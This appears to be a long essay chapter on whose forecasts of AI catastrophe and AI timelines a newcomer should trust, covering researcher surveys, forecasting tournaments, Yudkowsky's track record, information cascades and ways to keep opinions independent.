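Credentials do little to settle whose forecast of AI catastrophe to follow. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists their probabilities of catastrophe as 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and below 0.01% for LeCun. Their award shows that they understand how such systems learn, but a forecast of catastrophe also depends on how companies and governments will behave, and the award does not recognise expertise in that. Lewis's observer had the same trouble deciding whether to defer to explosives experts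 or physicists about the atomic bomb.

Nearly everyone a novice could consult about AI risk has an interest in the answer, so ignoring people with an interest would leave hardly anyone to listen to. Executives of AI companies raise money by promising rapid progress. Safety researchers depend on donors who think the danger is real. Machine-learning researchers would have to think badly of their own work if they expected it to kill people.

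### Counting AI researchers' opinions

Agreement is easier to measure. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues the year before, offering each $50 to respond. It received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

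AI Impacts had asked the same question twice before. In 2016, the combined forecast gave even odds of such machines by around 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, and in 2023 it was 2047. The date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of the change may reflect who answered, because the 2023 survey covered more venues. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an older survey with different respondents, had found even odds somewhere between 2040 and 2050.

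The wording of the question mattered more than the year of the survey. AI Impacts asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, which is close to its main question of when machines will do every task better and more cheaply. Their combined forecast gave even odds by 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for the main question. Wording also changed the answers about extinction. The median answer was 5% when the question was how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 10% when it was how likely this was to happen because humans were unable to control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Many respondents were probably making up a number on the spot.

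The survey is still good evidence that serious worry extends well beyond the AI safety community, though it is poor evidence for any particular probability or date. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The worry was also common among established researchers. About 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 56% of those whose work had more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with at least twenty years in their field.

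*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* warns that such surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. This would make the predicted dates too early, but they usually turned out to be too late.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagreed about such dangers could persuade one another. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and others specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accurate predictions and for explanations that improved other people's accuracy.

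*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the institute's full report gave medians of 3% for the specialists and 0.38% for the superforecasters, a difference of about eight times. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the two groups were supposed to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and converge on good estimates, but they did not.

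The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group who disagreed even more. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, it brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Two months of discussion narrowed the gap only slightly. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, but the other two were specialists, so the dispute didn't divide people neatly by profession. A novice following the discussion could have learned a good deal about the arguments, but would have struggled to say which side had the better case.

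By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, so the institute could score people on them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of the four questions about AI benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
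|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column shows how strongly each result favours the specialists. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models would improve, and anyone too pessimistic about one was likely to be too pessimistic about the rest, so the true figure must be much lower. The specialists were also wrong, though less so, since they gave only an 8.6% chance to something that then happened.

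The specialists' lead on AI looks less impressive alongside their forecasts about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The specialists thus expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but were more accurate only on AI. They may have understood AI better, or they may tend to be hopeful about whatever technology they study, and we can't tell which from four related AI questions.

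Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than a rule that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. This supports Lewis's recommendation to pool opinions, though even the pooled forecast was no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend.

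### Forecasts that came due

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% at the end of 2024, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026.

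The gap was even larger for research mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. The specialists in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) came closer, with a median estimate of a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving any of the prize problems by the end of 2027.

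Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, that AI specialists did somewhat better, and that the leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it. He suggests that when the leaders said something would happen in six months, one should have expected it in six to eighteen. He calls their error small, although a forecast of six months isn't very accurate if the event takes eighteen. Still, the leaders had the most obvious interest in exaggerating and were closer to the truth than many disinterested people, so a novice who relied only on Goldman's test of interests would have been badly misled.

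Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. The best-known forecast of rapid progress was a little too fast. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will soon be tested too. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher gave it only about a 6% chance.

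### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts repeatedly in 2026. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt more confident in them.

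Three months later they changed their forecasts drastically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. In the update, the forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

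Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. A speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their August model.

The group's record is easy to score because it publishes numbers and says when it was wrong. But anyone who adopted its August forecast had to abandon it by November, and the new one rests heavily on a single estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Other people revised their forecasts after reading the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers several of them, including Christiano and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, along with many sceptics. In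 the same month, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. A newcomer who sees so many forecasts move together should ask how many of the forecasters had new evidence of their own.

Newcomers can now consult AI systems as well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). They had led by about 20 points in spring 2025. A team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse than the best ten and trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so choosing whose forecasts to pool improved the result.

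De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reversed his view from the previous year and concluded that AI systems were close to the best human forecasters. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but Wilson's figures support him. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI systems equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and asks how far this skill extends to other kinds of questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Nobody has tested AI or human forecasters on a long series of questions about whether humanity would survive a new technology.

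### From capabilities to catastrophe

Having foreseen fast AI progress is not enough reason to trust someone's forecast about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who had been more accurate on 38 short-run questions gave neither consistently higher nor consistently lower probabilities of disaster by 2100.

A forecast of AI catastrophe combines at least two judgements, one about whether very powerful AI will exist by some date and one about what will happen if it does. Suppose a superforecaster gave powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and gave extinction a 0.76% chance if it arrived, for an overall risk of 0.38%. If the superforecaster became certain that powerful AI would arrive by then, the overall risk would rise only to 0.76%. A specialist's estimate of 3% would still be about four times higher. In this example, most of the disagreement is about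 whether people can keep control of such systems, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that.

Forecasts of extinction are also nearly impossible to score. Nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened, and a decade without it would provide little evidence. If the risks in the tournament were spread evenly over the years to 2100, the specialists would give a decade without AI-caused extinction a probability of about 99.6%, and the superforecasters about 99.95%. Such a decade would therefore favour the superforecasters by only about 1.003 to 1.

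Past accuracy about capabilities is still some reason to trust a forecaster's view of the danger. Some people dismissed the danger because they thought powerful AI was many decades away, and that reason no longer holds. Forecasters could build a more relevant record by predicting smaller events related to the control of AI, such as whether AI systems deceive their testers or whether a company delays a release after a warning.

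### Agreement among people who joined because they agreed

Goldman's test of agreement has a further problem in AI safety, because most people join the field after its arguments have persuaded them. Suppose 1,000 people read the case for AI risk, and it persuades 300 of them if it is sound and 100 if it is unsound. Only the people it persuades go to work in the field, so a newcomer who asks the field's members will find that they all accept the argument, whether or not it is sound. The useful evidence is the share of readers who were persuaded, which the newcomer can't learn from the field's members alone because the other 700 or 900 readers work elsewhere.

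In a sceptical 2023 post, the forecaster Nuño Sempere applied the same thought to arguments about AI risk, because he distrusted the way the community finds and spreads them. If ten people spend their careers looking for reasons to worry and one person occasionally looks for reasons not to, the community will end up with more and better-polished reasons to worry, even if equally many exist on each side. So a newcomer who reads everything and judges it fairly may still overestimate the risk. One reader who put the risk at around 5% replied that such doubts were already part of why people like him gave figures that low.

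People in every field tend to believe their field is important, but this is a stronger reason to discount a consensus in AI safety than in epidemiology. Few people become epidemiologists if they think epidemics don't matter, and nobody ignores epidemiologists for that reason. Epidemiologists regularly learn how many people an outbreak infected, which exposes those who always expect the worst. They also don't have to agree about any particular epidemic to enter the profession. In AI safety, the belief that leads people to join is close to the conclusion the newcomer wants to check. Lewis discounts the opinions of philosophers of religion for the same reason.

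A newcomer can get better evidence from people who examined the arguments without having chosen a career because of them. The tournament's superforecasters are one such group. Their low estimates are evidence against the safety community's higher ones, though their poor record of forecasting AI progress makes that evidence weaker. Machine-learning researchers are another such group. They entered their field for other reasons, and people who think AI is likely to kill everyone have some reason to avoid building it, so selection probably makes this group less worried. Many of them still give a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction, which is better evidence of danger than unanimity at a safety organisation would be. However, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and those who were worried may have been more likely to respond.

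### Yudkowsky's record

Some newcomers choose one person to trust, and many have chosen Yudkowsky. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel used Yudkowsky's old predictions to argue that newcomers should give his estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is clever and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology that could destroy humanity to arrive by 2010. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined that a few programmers with a new insight and little computing power could create an AI that would improve itself and quickly transform the world. AI has since depended heavily on huge amounts of computing power and data, which Garfinkel thought counted strongly against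 this picture. He also thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive despite their large gaps, and had not publicly taken his failed predictions into account.

Garfinkel said openly that he had picked unfavourable examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. But a novice can't estimate how often someone is right from a list of errors. Yudkowsky's record also includes a later success. In late 2021, he gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave about 8%. AI did win gold, and by the method used for the tournament, this favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by about 2 to 1 and over the superforecasters by about 7 to 1.

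Ngo objected that Garfinkel was using the wrong test. People who develop new ideas will make mistakes, and those with clean records have often never made a large claim. Scoring public statements also rewards people who report a cautious all-things-considered belief over those who report an independent impression. If everyone defers to the cautious people, they may be deferring to people who are deferring to others. Ngo thought that the main use of deference was to decide which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been exceptionally good at finding such ideas.

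Garfinkel replied that a person can be an unusually original thinker without having unusually accurate credences. That distinction seems right, and the two partly agreed, since Ngo also thought Yudkowsky was overconfident. They disagreed about what to do about it. Ngo would correct for the overconfidence and then give the corrected view substantial weight. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind a research project and everyone else gives them a 10% chance. Someone who halves his figure to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight gets 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.21, which makes the project about twice as promising as it would be without his view. Ngo thought a factor of two rarely changes a funding decision in a field this uncertain.

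The alignment researcher Rohin Shah answered that the differences can be far larger. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, then work to prevent a pandemic from causing extinction matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, such work keeps more than half its value. Ngo replied that people can't adopt a single number from Yudkowsky and ignore his other beliefs, including his belief that more money for AI safety would achieve little. Ngo is right that such beliefs belong together, but few newcomers know a thinker's whole view well enough to adopt it consistently, and the newcomers most likely to defer know the least about it.

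Garfinkel later added a note to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* saying he should have either dropped or more explicitly defended his overall claim about how much to defer. The objections don't refute his narrower point that Yudkowsky's ideas deserve attention but that Yudkowsky's track record gives no good reason to defer to his near-certainty of doom.

### Moving away from distrusted critics

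People can also let others determine their beliefs by moving away from whatever those others say. This habit, called anti-deference, feels independent because it involves disagreeing. Suppose a commentator announces every few months that AI progress has stalled. Someone in the AI safety community finds him rude and has seen him be wrong before, so when they hear his latest announcement, they become more confident that progress is speeding up.

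Bayes' rule shows why it is a mistake to believe the opposite of what the commentator says. If he is equally likely to say progress has stalled whether or not it has, his saying so is no evidence either way, and the listener's view should not change. The listener should become more confident that progress has continued only if the commentator is more likely to say it has stalled when it hasn't. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*. Reversing the answers of someone who was wrong about yes-or-no questions 99% of the time would give 99% accuracy, but that person would need to know a great deal to be wrong so reliably.

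Critics of the AI industry can make the same mistake. Todd recalls that when he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, many people accused him of believing company executives' hype. It was reasonable to think that the executives would talk about rapid progress whether or not it was coming, and therefore to ignore their statements and look at the evidence. Anyone who instead took the statements as a sign of slow progress ended up further from the truth.

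Anti-deference does the most harm when an unfriendly critic is right. Some outsiders who call the AI safety community insular also call its fears absurd, and a member who disagrees about the fears may feel bound to deny the insularity too. The publication Transformer, which has close ties to the community, has described much the same insularity. A member who doesn't believe the criticism from a hostile critic can ask whether it would have seemed plausible from a friend.

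## When a consensus is made of copied opinions

A newcomer who has decided which group to follow still has to judge how much its agreement is worth. If a hundred researchers gave similar dates in their AI timelines, their agreement would be strong evidence if they had studied the question separately, but hardly better than the opinions of three colleagues if they had all taken their dates from those three. The newcomer cannot tell these cases apart by counting the people who agree.

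### How many opinions a crowd is worth

Lewis's case for pooling opinions depends on errors cancelling out, as they do with the jar of sweets, where the mean of N independent estimates has variance σ²/N. Now suppose that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The variance of the mean is then σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. A group of k independent people would have a variance of σ²/k, and setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

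k = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about three. The last row of the table uses the rough number of people who worked full time on AI safety in 2025.

| Number of people | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 | Worth if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,100 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

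Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If the sources' errors have correlation ρ, that number never exceeds 1/ρ, no matter how many sources are added. The same limit appears in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012). At a correlation of 0.3, a newcomer who has heard ten people gains little from hearing ninety more like them, and would do better to look for one person whose errors are unrelated to the group's.

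The same correction applies to combining credences. *Tell Me Why* (2025) gives a rule for correlated evidence that multiplies each person's contribution to the log odds by 1/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). For the newcomer at 0.2 and the four colleagues at 0.8, all starting from 0.5, a correlation of 0.3 makes the multiplier 0.45 and lowers their joint credence from about 0.98 to about 0.87.

Correlated errors matter most when a group is unanimous. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one in 20 million questions. With a mild correlation, this rises to about one in 2,000, and with a stronger one, to about one in 66.

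Nobody knows the correlation for AI timelines, because measuring it would take many forecasts whose dates have passed. It is probably well above zero, since most forecasters have recently been wrong in the same direction. A group with a small effective number can still be right, as were the people who repeated Hassabis's prediction in 2018.

### How a cascade starts

People can end up copying one another even when each reasons perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this happens through information cascades. In a cascade, each person copies earlier choices and ignores their own private evidence, so later agreement adds no information.

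Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to join a new research programme, which has an even chance of being worthwhile. Each studies it privately and reaches a verdict that is right two times in three. Each also sees the earlier researchers' choices, but not their verdicts.

1. Ann goes first. She has only her own verdict, so she follows it.
2. Bob can infer Ann's verdict from her choice. If his agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the two verdicts cancel out and he tosses a coin.
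3. Carol sees both choices. If Ann and Bob chose differently, she has learned nothing useful and is in the position Ann was in. If both joined, she knows that Ann's verdict was favourable and that Bob's probably was.
4. Suppose both joined but Carol's own verdict is unfavourable. If the programme is worthwhile, Ann joins with probability 2/3 and Bob then joins with probability 5/6, so both join with probability 5/9. If it is worthless, both join with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. Their choices therefore favour the programme by 5 to 2. Carol's verdict lowers the odds to 5 to 4, which is still in favour, so she joins.
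5. Dan knows that Carol would have joined whatever she found, so her choice tells him nothing. He faces the same odds as she did and joins too, as does everyone after him.

If the programme is worthwhile, the first two researchers both join with probability 5/9, both stay away with probability 2/9, and split with probability 2/9. After a split, the next two start again. The group therefore settles on the right answer five times for every two times it settles on the wrong one, which makes it wrong about 29% of the time, however many people arrive. It also settles quickly, with only about a one in 1,800 chance that ten people go by without starting a cascade.

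A researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching the others helps very little. If all the verdicts were public, the majority of 101 researchers would be right more than 99.9% of the time, by Condorcet's calculation. Carol's copying is reasonable because it makes her more likely to be right, but it hides her own verdict from everyone who comes later.

After 199 people have joined, the odds that the programme is good are still only 5 to 2, because the last 197 people added no information. A newcomer who arrives at that point may still feel almost certain that it is good. The order of arrival also matters. If the first two verdicts are favourable and the next two unfavourable, everyone joins, while the same four verdicts in reverse order would keep everyone out.

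Such a consensus is easy to overturn. If someone publishes one more unfavourable verdict, the odds fall from 5:2 to 5:4. The next researcher who also reaches an unfavourable verdict then puts the odds at 5:8 and stays out. Conformity is much harder to overturn when people enforce it by punishing dissenters.

### What the cascade depends on

The 29% figure depends partly on Bob's coin. If everyone in his position followed their own verdict instead, two matching choices would always reflect two matching verdicts, and the group would be wrong 20% of the time. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the thirty years of research since the original model, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out that people who slightly overrate their own judgement are more likely to act on it, which reveals what they found and helps the people after them. This modestly supports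 Yudkowsky's position, because someone who trusts their own reasoning too much may be less accurate but more useful to the group.

A slightly better-informed leader can make matters worse. If Ann's verdict is a little more reliable than anyone else's, Bob should always copy her, and then the whole group relies on one person's evidence. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. Some courts still do, including those of the US Navy. A research team could do the same by having its best-known member speak last.

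The model's most important assumption is that people see one another's choices but not their reasons. AI safety researchers publish their reasons at length, so the pure model describes them badly. Someone who reads that a researcher left a programme because its method failed on larger models learns much more than Carol does from watching Bob. *Tell Me Why* finds that explanations are most useful when people's evidence partly overlaps, because a listener can then tell which evidence they have already counted. But a newcomer who can't follow the explanations is in Carol's position and sees only who believes what.

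The model also allows only two choices. If people instead announce exact credences, each announcement reveals something about the speaker's own evidence, and cascades usually don't form. But they can form again if people have to round their credences. Suppose people may answer only "no", "fifty-fifty" or "yes", lose points in proportion to the square of their error, and have verdicts that are right 70% of the time. The first person's credence will be 0.7 or 0.3, and "fifty-fifty" is the nearest answer to both. So the first person says "fifty-fifty" whatever they found, the second learns nothing from it, and everyone goes on giving the same answer.

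Cascades therefore seem more likely in decisions than in forecasts. A researcher can forecast 37% instead of 40%, but has to take a job or turn it down, and a funder usually has to approve a project or reject it. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence from other fields that patients waiting for a transplant have turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did, and that financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade copied other people's mistaken choices instead of using their own information.

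### Experiments with shared estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see one another's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders the police had registered in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered each question five times and earned money for every answer close to the truth. For two of the questions, the students saw the group's average between rounds. For another two they saw everyone's answers, and for the other two they saw no one else's answers.

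Seeing other people's answers made the students' estimates much more alike, but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's combined estimate. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. An observer working outwards from the middle of the 12 estimates had to include about one more on each side before the range contained the truth. The students also became more confident than those who had not seen other people's answers.

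The squared error of a group's mean equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the true answer is 100 and two people say 80 and 140. Their squared errors are 400 and 1,600, which average 1,000. The variance is 900, so the squared error of their mean, 110, is 100. If both people then change their answers to 110, their average squared error falls to 100 and the variance falls to 0, so the mean's squared error is still 100. But someone asking for advice now hears two people agree on 110 instead of a range that includes the truth.

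So the experiment is less damaging to the case for deference than its title suggests. The combined error fell slightly, and since the students' estimates converged, the typical student must have ended up closer to the truth. Deferring helped individual students, but their agreement misled anyone who took it as a measure of how much they knew, including the students themselves. The result is also hard to generalise because the average that students saw was an ordinary mean, which a few wild guesses could distort. For example, the mean of all the first answers to a question about Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184.

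Later studies were more favourable to discussion. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) had American students answer 16 questions alone, talk online for 90 seconds in groups of 8 to 10, and answer again. Second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. For the population of London, the typical error fell from 4.8 million to about 2.2 million. Students who answered twice without talking didn't improve on any question. But these results are for individuals' errors, which can fall just because people move towards the middle of their group, so they conflict less with those of Lorenz and colleagues than they appear to.

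Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that the group's own estimate can improve too. They randomly assigned people to networks with equal influence, networks with concentrated influence, or a control group. Group estimates became more accurate when influence was equal and less accurate when it was concentrated. Influence can improve an average if people who know more also change their answers less. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people say 95 and 145, which average 120. If the better-informed person moves only to 100 while the other moves to 125, the average improves to 112.5.

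Concentrated influence isn't always harmful, however. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments, including those of Lorenz, Becker and their colleagues, with 2,885 participants in total. Groups did better with equal influence when first estimates were spread fairly evenly around the middle, but better with unequal influence when a few people had made enormous overestimates. Those few guesses can pull a plain average far too high, and an influential member picked at random is unlikely to have made one of them.

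Answers about AI timelines often have the same lopsided shape, because they can extend centuries into the future but not into the past. That isn't a good reason to let one forecaster dominate, because the median already limits the effect of extreme answers and the community doesn't choose its influential members at random. These experiments also used questions with known answers, about which most people had a little knowledge of their own, and discussion helps less when everyone has read the same three reports.

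### Whom people said they followed

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) gives the fullest results of the survey, which asked people whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. Clarke advertised it in October 2022 in the forum post that warned about timelines coming from the same ten people, and any user of the EA Forum or LessWrong could take part. The 91 respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra. Giving the three answers three, two and one points instead of counting them equally changed the ranking only slightly.

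Clarke had expected respondents to name a narrower range of people, and more of them to rely on Metaculus or on surveys of AI researchers. But Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky with Cotra's "biological anchors" model because their views relied on similar assumptions or arguments. A respondent who listed all three as their top three choices may have been consulting little more than one opinion.

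The survey can't show how much copying there was, because it had no questions about how much weight respondents gave to each person or what they counted as a view of their own. Someone who had spent an afternoon reading Cotra's report could truthfully have answered either "myself" or "Cotra". The results also don't show whom the named people deferred to, though Clarke suspected that some of the less popular names were deferring to the popular ones. To find out, someone would have to put the same questions to the people named. The survey closed before ChatGPT came out, so it is poor evidence about whom people follow in 2026.

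### Decision theory in 2016

Copying also affects what a field works on. Benson-Tilsen, who studied decision theory in 2016 mainly because Yudkowsky did, argues in *The problem of graceful deference* that many people's deference to Yudkowsky distorted the whole field. He thinks the field put too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory", his term for convincing everyone not to build artificial general intelligence. He regards this as a correlated failure, in which many people made the same mistake because they were following the same person.

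Suppose each of ten groups has an 80% chance of neglecting public persuasion. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten neglect it is about 11%. If nine of them copy the tenth, the chance is 80%. Copying doesn't make the average group more likely to be mistaken, but it makes the field much more likely to have nobody working on public persuasion.

Benson-Tilsen thinks people could have avoided this while still deferring, by being more open to approaches they weren't suited to or couldn't evaluate, and by saying whom they were following. A listener would then have heard "Yudkowsky thinks this" instead of "everyone thinks this", and could have checked whether Yudkowsky did. Benson-Tilsen has the same complaint about the current assumption that artificial general intelligence will arrive within a decade. He considers it somewhat overconfident and less widely held than it looks, and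 would rather argue with a named person than with "an amorphous unaccountable ooze".

Wei Dai replied that people could have deferred less, by learning from Yudkowsky's writings and then making up their own minds. Dai had publicly argued against several of Yudkowsky's strategic decisions at the time. For example, Dai thought Yudkowsky was wrong to believe that a small team could win a race to build advanced AI while also taking the trouble to make it safe, and that he worried too little that aiming for a technological solution would inspire others to try the same thing. Dai thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to the problem, but that people had wrongly trusted him to choose a strategy as well.

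Benson-Tilsen still considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, and takes the episode as proof that deferring does harm even when people defer to the right person. Asked why he had deferred, he cited his youth and the ordinary human wish to conform to one's group. He denied that working for Yudkowsky's institute was a reason, and said that being paid had made him feel more obliged to think for himself.

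Dai seems right that disclosure alone would not have been enough. If every decision theorist had said "mainly because Yudkowsky does", public persuasion would have stayed just as neglected until somebody acted on the information. But it is hard to tell how much of the neglect came from deference. People with mathematical training might have chosen technical work anyway, and publicity had its own risks. One reader of the exchange suspected that a main effect of Yudkowsky's warnings was to draw young people into building AI.

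### Keeping opinions separate

The easiest remedy is for people to report their independent impression alongside their all-things-considered belief. Suppose Alice's own credence in a claim is 0.8, and Bob's and Carol's are both 0.2. Bob hears Alice's credence, averages it with his own, and reports 0.5. Carol hears both reports, averages them with her own 0.2, and also gets 0.5. The average of the three independent impressions is 0.4. Carol's figure is higher because she counted Alice twice, once directly and once through Bob. Bob could have prevented this by also reporting his original 0.2.

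However, Bob may not be able to say what he would have thought on his own. A reader of Clarke's original post said that the two credences are hard to keep apart and that they blend together over time. Someone who has spent five years among people with short timelines can't easily subtract their influence. Asking everyone for an independent impression may also lead people who don't have one to make one up, so they need to be free to answer "none".

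Naming the person one defers to is easier, and people with no view of their own can still do it. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke suggested ways to do this. For example, someone might say that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, but don't know whether they accept its assumptions. A listener who hears this from six people knows that they all used the same model. The habit may be hard to establish, though. One reader had spent a year asking people whom they were deferring to, and many didn't answer or said only that they had heard it from a lot of people. Even when people do name someone, that person may be repeating someone else.

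Collecting estimates before discussion has the best experimental support. In the Delphi method, people give private estimates, a moderator circulates the estimates and reasons anonymously, and everyone revises. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1999 review in which the method usually produced better answers than either pooling independent estimates or holding an ordinary discussion. Collecting estimates first also prevents the simplest kind of cascade, since Carol must write down her verdict before she learns what Ann and Bob chose. A grantmaking committee can easily do this by having its members score each application before they meet. It helps less with AI timelines, because members of the community have been hearing one another's estimates for years. It should work best on new questions, such as what a recent test result implies.

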